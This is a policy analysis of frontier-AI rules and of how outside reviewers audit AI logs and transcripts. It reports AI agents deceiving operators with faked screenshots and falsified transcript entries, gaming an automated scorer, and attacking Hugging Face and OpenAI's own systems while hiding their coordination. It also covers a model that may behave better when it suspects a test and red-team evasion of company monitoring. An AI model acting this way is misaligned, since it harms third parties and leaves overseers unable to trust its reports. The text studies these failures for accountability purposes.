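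Signatories must also involve independent outside evaluators in testing before release, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be acceptable, or they searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, they must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. Evaluators can then produce new test records, which are valuable because the company no longer chooses all the cases. This access does not entitle them to see what the model did for a customer.

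The code's longest retention period, ten years from the model's release, applies to descriptions of the model's design, tests and safeguards, and to the main decisions in the company's risk assessment. Neither this rule nor the five-year rule for incident documentation covers an ordinary transcript, unless it becomes part of a test or an incident.

Other measures concern how the company is organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the commitment to make particular people responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must describe this allocation in its safety framework. An inspector could use this description to identify who should have noticed a problem, but would need other records to check whether they did.

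### California's SB 53

California's law has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires three main kinds of evidence besides incident reports.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It must also address the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

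Every frontier developer has to provide a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators took part.

The third kind concerns developers' internal use of their own models, which the public cannot observe. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. A developer might report that agents tried to get around a control twelve times and that it considers the risk low. The Office could not have learned this from outside, but it would be reading a summary of the developer's own assessment, without seeing the transcripts.

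SB 53 does not require developers to log individual uses or give access to operating records. If a company redacts a published document, for instance to protect a trade secret, it must keep the unredacted version for five years, but it does not have to keep the data behind the document.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. This gives the published documents more legal weight than ordinary corporate reports. But to prove that a company broke its framework, the state needs evidence of what the company and its models did. Employees could supply some of it, since the law protects whistleblowers, but only if they know about the problem and the records still exist.

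### New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature originally passed it in 2025, went further on test records. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterwards.

That duty would have produced better evidence than a published summary. To repeat a hacking test, an outside laboratory needs the instructions given to the model, the tools it could use, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. The laboratory could then check whether a reassuring result depended on a weak test. But the records would have covered only tests, not customers' runs.

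The 2026 amendments probably removed the duty to keep replicable test records, because they replaced most of the original text with provisions modelled on California's, which contain no such duty. The law still requires a published framework and transparency reports. Companies benefit from having similar rules in both states, but outsiders would lose a way to check test results.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes the three states' approach as one of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies independent third-party audits as what the Illinois version adds. An audit can give an outsider access to operating records, but how much the auditor sees depends on what the audit has to establish. An auditor can confirm online that a company published its framework, but has to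 examine the monitoring records to confirm that the company monitored its agents as promised.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

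Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to House committees on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, describes it as "a visibility bill at heart". Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Large developers have also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

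Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they do. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, although the developer could pay for the audit. Very large developers would face a further assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence. It would judge whether the developer's framework, governance and monitoring are good enough, not just whether the developer follows its own rules. The government would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the organisation lost its independence or new technology made its methods obsolete.

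According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would require developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

The July bill's provisions on frameworks, yearly audits and the licensing of verifiers do not require anyone to log individual uses or retain transcripts. Auditors could still get such records indirectly, by checking whether a developer follows its own framework. For example, if a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every attempt by an agent to bypass a control, the auditor has to see evidence of those reviews. But a developer can reduce the evidence it has to provide by promising less. The regulator could limit this problem when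 it sets minimum requirements for frameworks, as the bill requires.

The bill would also count more events as critical safety incidents than the state laws do. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did not require actual harm but left out cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July text added deception and covers loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. An agent that escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems could therefore qualify, whereas California's law would probably require an injury. The wider definition would lead to more reports, but they still wouldn't have to include logs.

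The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is a licensing scheme. Hashim and colleagues explain that developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and that independent verification organisations would supply the evaluations. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that he favoured placing "truly independent monitors" within AI companies. Such monitors could presumably see operating records, but Hashim and colleagues mention no duty to keep logs in their description of the bill.

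The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Its November outline included safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and again before release. Most measures would start only after 18 months.

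Neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions a logging duty in the SAFE AI Act, but two of the Act's provisions would be hard to apply without operating records. The government could require a company to maintain a specified level of human oversight, and the company could hardly prove that people reviewed its agents' work without records of the reviews. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and a court would need evidence of what the model did.

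Liability might lead a developer to keep complete transcripts to show that a customer's instruction caused the damage. It might equally lead the developer to delete them early, because they could prove the claim against it. A liability rule therefore works better with a minimum retention period or a presumption against a company that cannot produce its records.

The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is narrower but comes closer to covering operating records. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would let federal evaluators request a company's internal figures on how much of its AI development is done by AI, including estimates of the work done without human review and the methods behind those estimates. Evaluators could use the methods to judge whether the figures are credible, but they would still receive totals, not the underlying runs.

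| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence | Duty to log individual uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | Model reports, outside evaluations, monitoring after release | None; logging is one optional method of monitoring |
| SB 53 | In force | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk | None |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | None |
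| FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Framework, yearly audit, outside verification | None in the July provisions on frameworks and audits |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Outside evaluation before approval | None mentioned in Hashim and colleagues' comparison |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests, framework, incident reports | None mentioned by its sponsors or in the comparison |

### Voluntary pledges and Amodei's proposals

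The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed in late September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and says the audits are to be internal and external. It also reports that the White House was considering making the terms binding.

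Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as inviting the companies to "police yourselves". That criticism is fair for the internal controls and the boards, which belong to the company. It is less clearly fair for the external audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. How much the audits add to the evidence depends on whether the auditors can demand transcripts or must work from what the company prepares for them.

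Six countries and ten companies signed another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, but the pledge sets no deadlines. A company that decided outside testing was inappropriate for a particular model might not be breaking the pledge.

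*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes binding legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. These proposals have no legal force. They too are mostly about assessing models, although evaluators inside a company could learn a good deal from its operating records if the law gave them access.

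### Whether testing the model is enough

Legislators have reasonable grounds for focusing on models. The dangers that frontier laws target, such as help with building a biological weapon, depend on what a model can do. Testers can look for that ability before release, and one set of tests then informs decisions about millions of uses. If a model fails at every stage of a dangerous task even when experts try hard to make it succeed, an ordinary user is unlikely to do better. Records of use would reveal a catastrophe only after people had died. Logging every conversation would also reduce privacy, since the logs would contain the secrets of people who have done nothing wrong.

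This argument is convincing for abilities but weaker for behaviour. A test can show that the coding agent is able to delete a database, but the retailer needed to know whether the agent would delete a live one when asked to clear out old data on a server with confusing names, where it had more access than the job required. The developer cannot reproduce every customer's server, so its tests cover only a sample of the situations the agent will encounter.

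Rare failures are hard to catch by testing. Suppose an agent takes a destructive step by mistake in one run out of 100,000. A developer that tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then run the agent ten million times, they should expect about a hundred failures. Testers can improve the odds by choosing difficult cases, but only for the kinds of failure they think of. A model may also behave more carefully if it detects that it is being tested, and then more tests of the same sort would not help.

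Internal use is another gap, because companies often use their best models themselves for months before release. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* makes this point in support of mandatory outside assessment. It draws on a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, which documented 44 incidents of agents cheating, overstepping their tasks or deceiving their operators. In one, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished its work, and someone who saw only the final result would have had no reason to doubt it.

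The review partly supports testing as well, since METR also found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest test tasks. Good tests can evidently reveal a tendency to cheat, but a company has to check the records of past runs to find out which results an agent faked. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would narrow the gap in timing, but they would not replace those records.

Testing methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that an earlier federal draft relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to build. It also warned that Congress might abolish state laws before the replacement worked. The December proposals avoid that danger by leaving stronger state laws in place, but they still need competent assessors.

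Tests are a much better guide than records of use for deciding whether to release a model that might help build a weapon, but records are much better for finding out why something went wrong. Records also improve the tests, because a developer that studies the retailer's transcript can turn the confusing server into a test case for the next version. Lawmakers could get much of this benefit without making developers store everyone's conversations, for example by requiring them to keep transcripts of internal agents and of runs in which an agent takes a destructive action.

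### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulations to serve its interests. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The reasoning behind such a charge is that audits and licences cost a small developer roughly as much as a large one, so established companies can afford them and may welcome the burden on their rivals.

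Critics who want stricter rules suspect the companies of seeking light rules for themselves rather than heavy ones for their competitors. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

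The size thresholds address much of Sacks's complaint. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a start-up that had spent less than $1 billion on AI development would be exempt from the framework and the yearly audit, and only a handful of the largest companies would need outside verification. A licensing scheme such as the MONITOR Act deserves more suspicion, because a slow regulator can delay any company's release by months, and a small company may not survive the delay.

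Keeping companies from writing the standards would address Hashim's worry. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to make audits mandatory and independent. The FRONTIER Act's rules on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest serve the same purpose, but a developer that chooses and pays its yearly auditor can still favour a lenient one.

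A company can more easily present itself well in a safety framework or risk summary, where it decides what to measure and how to describe the result, than in a complete log that an outsider can check against another company's records. Requiring such logs would also do little to keep out new companies, because storing text is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Giving outsiders access to operating records could therefore make it harder for companies to benefit from rules they helped to write.

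### The coding agent under the frontier rules

Suppose the software company is a large developer in California and its model is large enough to count as a frontier model. The company would publish its safety framework and a transparency report describing what the model is for and how the company assessed catastrophic risks. The retailer would probably find nothing in either document about deleted databases, because losing an online shop's data falls far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

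If the company had signed the EU code, the AI Office might hold a model report with results from coding tests. Those results could show that the model sometimes misreads instructions, which would make the retailer's account more plausible. The company might also have chosen to log the run as part of its monitoring after release, but the code would not entitle the retailer to a copy of the log.

The federal bills would change less than their aims suggest. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company's auditor would check whether it followed its framework, so a single deletion would matter only if the framework covered such accidents. The company could argue that it never lost control of the model, because the agent used access that the retailer had granted. The SAFE AI Act might help the retailer more. If the retailer counted as a third party under the act's liability rule, it could sue over the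 unintended deletion and ask the court to order the company to produce the transcript. But the company could reply that the retailer was its customer and had asked for data to be deleted.

If the model were below the thresholds, none of these rules would apply, although the agent could do the same damage. A model's size is a reasonable guide to whether it could help cause a catastrophe, but a poor guide to whether an agent with a shop's administrator password will delete the wrong database.

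## How outside reviewers examine operating records

Several of the frontier AI laws and bills rely on outside auditors or evaluators. How much these reviewers can establish from logs and transcripts depends mainly on who chose the records and what the reviewers are allowed to publish about them.

### The steps of a review

Suppose the loan agent decided 40,000 applications in 2028, and the bank's supervisor asks an outside reviewer how often false fraud warnings led the agent to refuse people. A careful review would go roughly as follows.

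1. Agree the questions. A reviewer can use records to answer "How often did a false fraud warning lead to a refusal in 2028?" but not "Is the agent safe?" The reviewer should also write down what the review leaves out, so that readers don't mistake an unexamined topic for a clean result.
2. Define the full set of records. Here that means one run for each of the 40,000 applications. The reviewer can check the number against a record that the bank didn't write, such as the credit bureau's count of the bank's requests.
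3. Draw a sample at random from the full set.
4. Check integrity. If the log is tamper-evident, the reviewer compares it with the hashes that the supervisor holds. The fraud firm's own entries, if they still exist, are a further check.
5. Interpret each sampled run. For a fraud warning about an address, the reviewer has to find out where the applicant really lived. It helps if two people read some of the same runs separately, because a count of false warnings means little if they often disagree.
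6. Replay the case where possible. The reviewer gives the same version of the agent the same application with the address corrected, and does so several times, because a model can answer differently each time.
7. Publish the findings and state the redactions. Readers need to know where the bank removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it.

The bank should finalize the list of runs before the reviewer draws the sample. It could give the supervisor a hash of all 40,000 application numbers, and the reviewer would then pick numbers at random. That way, the bank can't drop an awkward case from the list after learning that the reviewer wants to see it.

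### What a random sample can reveal

If a share p of all records has a fault, a randomly drawn record is sound with probability 1 − p. The chance that n such records are all sound is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one faulty record is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of records contain a fault, a reviewer who checks a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one example, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If only 0.1% of records contain the fault, the chance drops to about 26%, since 0.999^300 is about 0.74.

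| Records in the sample | Chance of finding a fault present in 1% | Chance of finding a fault present in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A clean sample of 300 is therefore good evidence that a fault affects less than about 1% of the bank's applications, but the fault could still occur at a lower rate. Even a rate of 0.1% would affect 40 applicants a year.

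These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer noticed only 37% of them, as the human panel did in Dai and colleagues' experiments, the chance of finding a fault present in 1% of records with a sample of 300 would fall from 95% to about 67%.

The formula doesn't apply if the company picks the sample, because the records no longer have an equal chance of selection. If 400 of the bank's 40,000 runs were faulty, the bank could hand over 300 of the other 39,600, and the reviewer would find no faults however carefully they read. Even an honest employee who pulls the runs that led to complaints will miss every applicant who gave up without complaining. Such a selection can help explain a known problem, but it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

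### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, the non-profit AI evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account.

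The parties agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside OpenAI or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
- What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did the agents actively conceal what they did?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the nature of the hacking exercise contribute to the misbehaviour?

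OpenAI requested the last question on the list. The day before the agreement, METR had published a general proposal for investigating incidents like this one. The list omitted three topics from that proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. That left out the agents' unsanctioned message boards during training, which went back to May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The review also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its internal investigation.

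Within those limits, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared place to leave messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The exercise's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Many agents therefore looked for a way to fool the automated scorer instead, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway to help the group.

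This would have been hard to discover by reading one transcript at a time. The investigators had to match messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them. This is the same linking problem as in the loan case, but with 1,200 agents instead of two.

### How the investigators found the missing transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then, at the team's request, about 200 more. OpenAI staff had selected these transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Such a search is a sensible way to start an investigation, but it finds only activity that the searchers already know how to describe.

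The team could test the selection because it also had a copy of the message board. It drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. Only three of the 15 writers appeared in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, METR estimates that the first set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

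OpenAI had earlier chosen to proceed with the incomplete set because collecting more transcripts would take time, provided the report stated the set's limits. After its own check confirmed the gap, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts. This time it searched for any run in the hacking exercise that touched the main message board during the incident, a simple method similar to one the team had proposed. The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

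The team repeated the test on the larger set. Of 100 random messages, it traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent in the set, but could not trace one. METR concludes that agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone only narrowly supports "over 95%", since one untraced message in 100 is statistically compatible with a true untraced share of almost 5%. The transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the board's activity, because some ended early and others lost stretches when the agents' software environment was reset.

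The new transcripts changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened, as well as their figures. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. The transcripts showed that it was the name of an agent, usually one that assigned work to hundreds of others.

The most useful lesson for anyone writing rules about access is probably that the investigators found the gap only because they had a second record with broader coverage than the transcripts. If OpenAI had given them only the first 285 transcripts, they could have described those runs accurately without knowing that they had missed about 70% of the activity.

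The records had integrity problems too. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts held some falsified entries. The ones it found were small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on. The team thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, since it saw them try to edit or delete messages but never succeed. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, according to its publication list, *Updates*.

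### Dating and interpreting the records

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those in the time available. Without them, nobody could tell which agent had discovered something first. The team therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in a web server's reply, and used them to estimate the times of the actions in between.

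To test the method, the team hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, most of these trials came from stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which broadly agreed with the estimates. The team would not have needed to estimate times if the recorder had logged one for each action.

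Interpreting the transcripts was the weakest step. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days, so the team delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. The investigators read selected passages and tried to check the results.

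The analysis agents made mistakes that a competent person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators did not have time to read much of it.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have detected them.

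METR argues that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the available time without AI, which seems right. But future reviewers could measure the problem better by planting known faults in some transcripts and counting how many the analysis agents find, or by having another developer's model repeat the searches. If the company refuses to send its transcripts to a competitor, reviewers could run a downloadable model on the company's own machines.

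### What OpenAI could remove from the report

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the internal model had been trained and used. The two sides negotiated how to describe the redactions, and a statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

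The investigators stand by their conclusions, but they write that they knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions.

Readers can follow the method and its failures in some detail, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis because the transcripts stayed there.

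### What a replay adds

The investigators could not question the internal model or run it again because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could read the reasons the agents gave, but they could not test whether a different instruction would have stopped the agents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to run such a test after an incident of its own. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with internet access on and safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

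*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how AISI replayed the scenario to test whether the model had taken the project for part of the exercise, which was a reasonable guess from the log. The attack rate did not fall when AISI told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Both the innocent explanation and the idea that the model could not recognise the harm therefore look weak. AISI could hardly have learned this from the original log, which covered only what happened under the original instructions.

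Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may be better behaved, or they may be more careful when they suspect a test, and reviewers can't tell which from the attack rate alone.

A replay would suit the case of the deleted database. A reviewer could restore the retailer's server from a backup in a closed environment and give the coding agent the same instruction fifty times. Suppose the agent deleted the live database in twenty of those runs. The reviewer could then give the live database a clearer name and repeat the fifty runs. If the deletions stopped, the confusing name was probably part of the cause.

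A replay works only if the same version of the model still exists, and a rule that requires a company to keep its logs doesn't require it to keep an old model available. The replay also needs the original instruction and a good record of the server, so it can supplement the transcript but not replace it.

### From single reviews to standing access

The Hugging Face investigation began after an incident. METR has also been reviewing companies without waiting for one, and the terms of these reviews changed considerably during 2026.

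METR's broadest exercise covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make these deployments hard to shut down.

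The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact non-public information from it. METR disclosed a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave at any point before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. With four participants, outsiders could easily have missed an exit. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

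Other reviews gave Anthropic more control. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, relying mainly on what Anthropic told it, including an interview, answers to a questionnaire and scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

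On 14 October, METR published its general approach to risk assessment. Its later reports rely on one part of that approach, which lets the evaluator disclose whether the company made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This modest condition prevents a company from removing evidence and leaving the impression that none existed.

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement, in which the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people have company equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it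 decides what falls into them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes examples such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

| Review | What the reviewers could use | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Could redact, or leave silently; no approval of the final text |
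| Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The company's data and ten working days with the model | Could edit the summary |
| Anthropic's misalignment report, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact |
| Employee-like access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk staff | Could redact in set categories; no veto |

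The first results of high-level access at Anthropic came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

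In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A company with a veto could have blocked that statement from being published. The new terms let METR disagree with Anthropic publicly, but in this case they did not let it disclose most of its reasons.

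Reviewers have also tested the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. METR lists a three-week exercise at OpenAI, published on 22 October, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee looked for ways around the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. Such tests matter for logs because a reviewer who relies on a company's alerts will also miss whatever the alerts miss.

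Google DeepMind has tried another way to protect secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes audit work there by AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The work used a secure enclave, a computing environment where outsiders can examine material under technical restrictions. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, calls this a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". An enclave could make a company more willing to let auditors read its raw transcripts, but it doesn't determine what the auditors may publish afterwards.

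### Whether the reviewers are independent

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei had promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges makes four main objections.

SE Gyges considers social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules on accountants' independence would probably disqualify METR staff with such ties from auditing Anthropic.

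The second is money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of the models they sell. SE Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre that METR grew out of and, more recently, a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. SE Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

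SE Gyges also objects that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to check a company with thousands. The last objection, which Gyges ranks as the least important, is that Anthropic can withdraw the access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

A company's power to end a review looks like the most important source of bias. Friendships and funding might also bias a reviewer, and readers can look for signs of that in the published work. But the threat of losing access gives a reviewer a reason to be lenient even without friends at the company, and METR's own statements suggest that this has some effect. In the four-company report, METR says its need for good relationships with companies influenced both the silent exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly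 relevant to its main assessment. Careful writers might cut such claims anyway, but METR gives the relationship as part of the reason.

The other objections have reasonable replies. METR publishes its conflicts of interest, and much of SE Gyges's case rests on those disclosures. It has also criticised the companies it depends on, most clearly over Anthropic's warning threshold. Its small size is less of a problem when a review has a narrow question and a random sample, since three people could read 300 loan decisions in a few weeks. Cases like the Hugging Face incident, where METR had to rely on an AI model it didn't fully trust, are harder for a small team. METR is also growing, and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

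In an older statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". That answers the charge that METR exaggerated its role at the time, but it does less to help Anthropic justify its own comparison with banking.

Some criticism of evaluators is political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have accused some evaluators of close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. This criticism suggests that reviewers may exaggerate dangers, whereas SE Gyges's suggests that they may excuse companies. Both concerns would be smaller if several organisations with different funders reviewed the same records.

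The scope of the Hugging Face investigation also drew objections. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to only seven questions, which largely excluded the most alarming events, in which agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. After the investigators complained about gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them broader data. It also confirmed that its first selection had missed most of the activity, which a company seeking a whitewash would be unlikely to do. But OpenAI could have refused the broader access, and the investigators could then only have said so in their report, subject to OpenAI's redactions.

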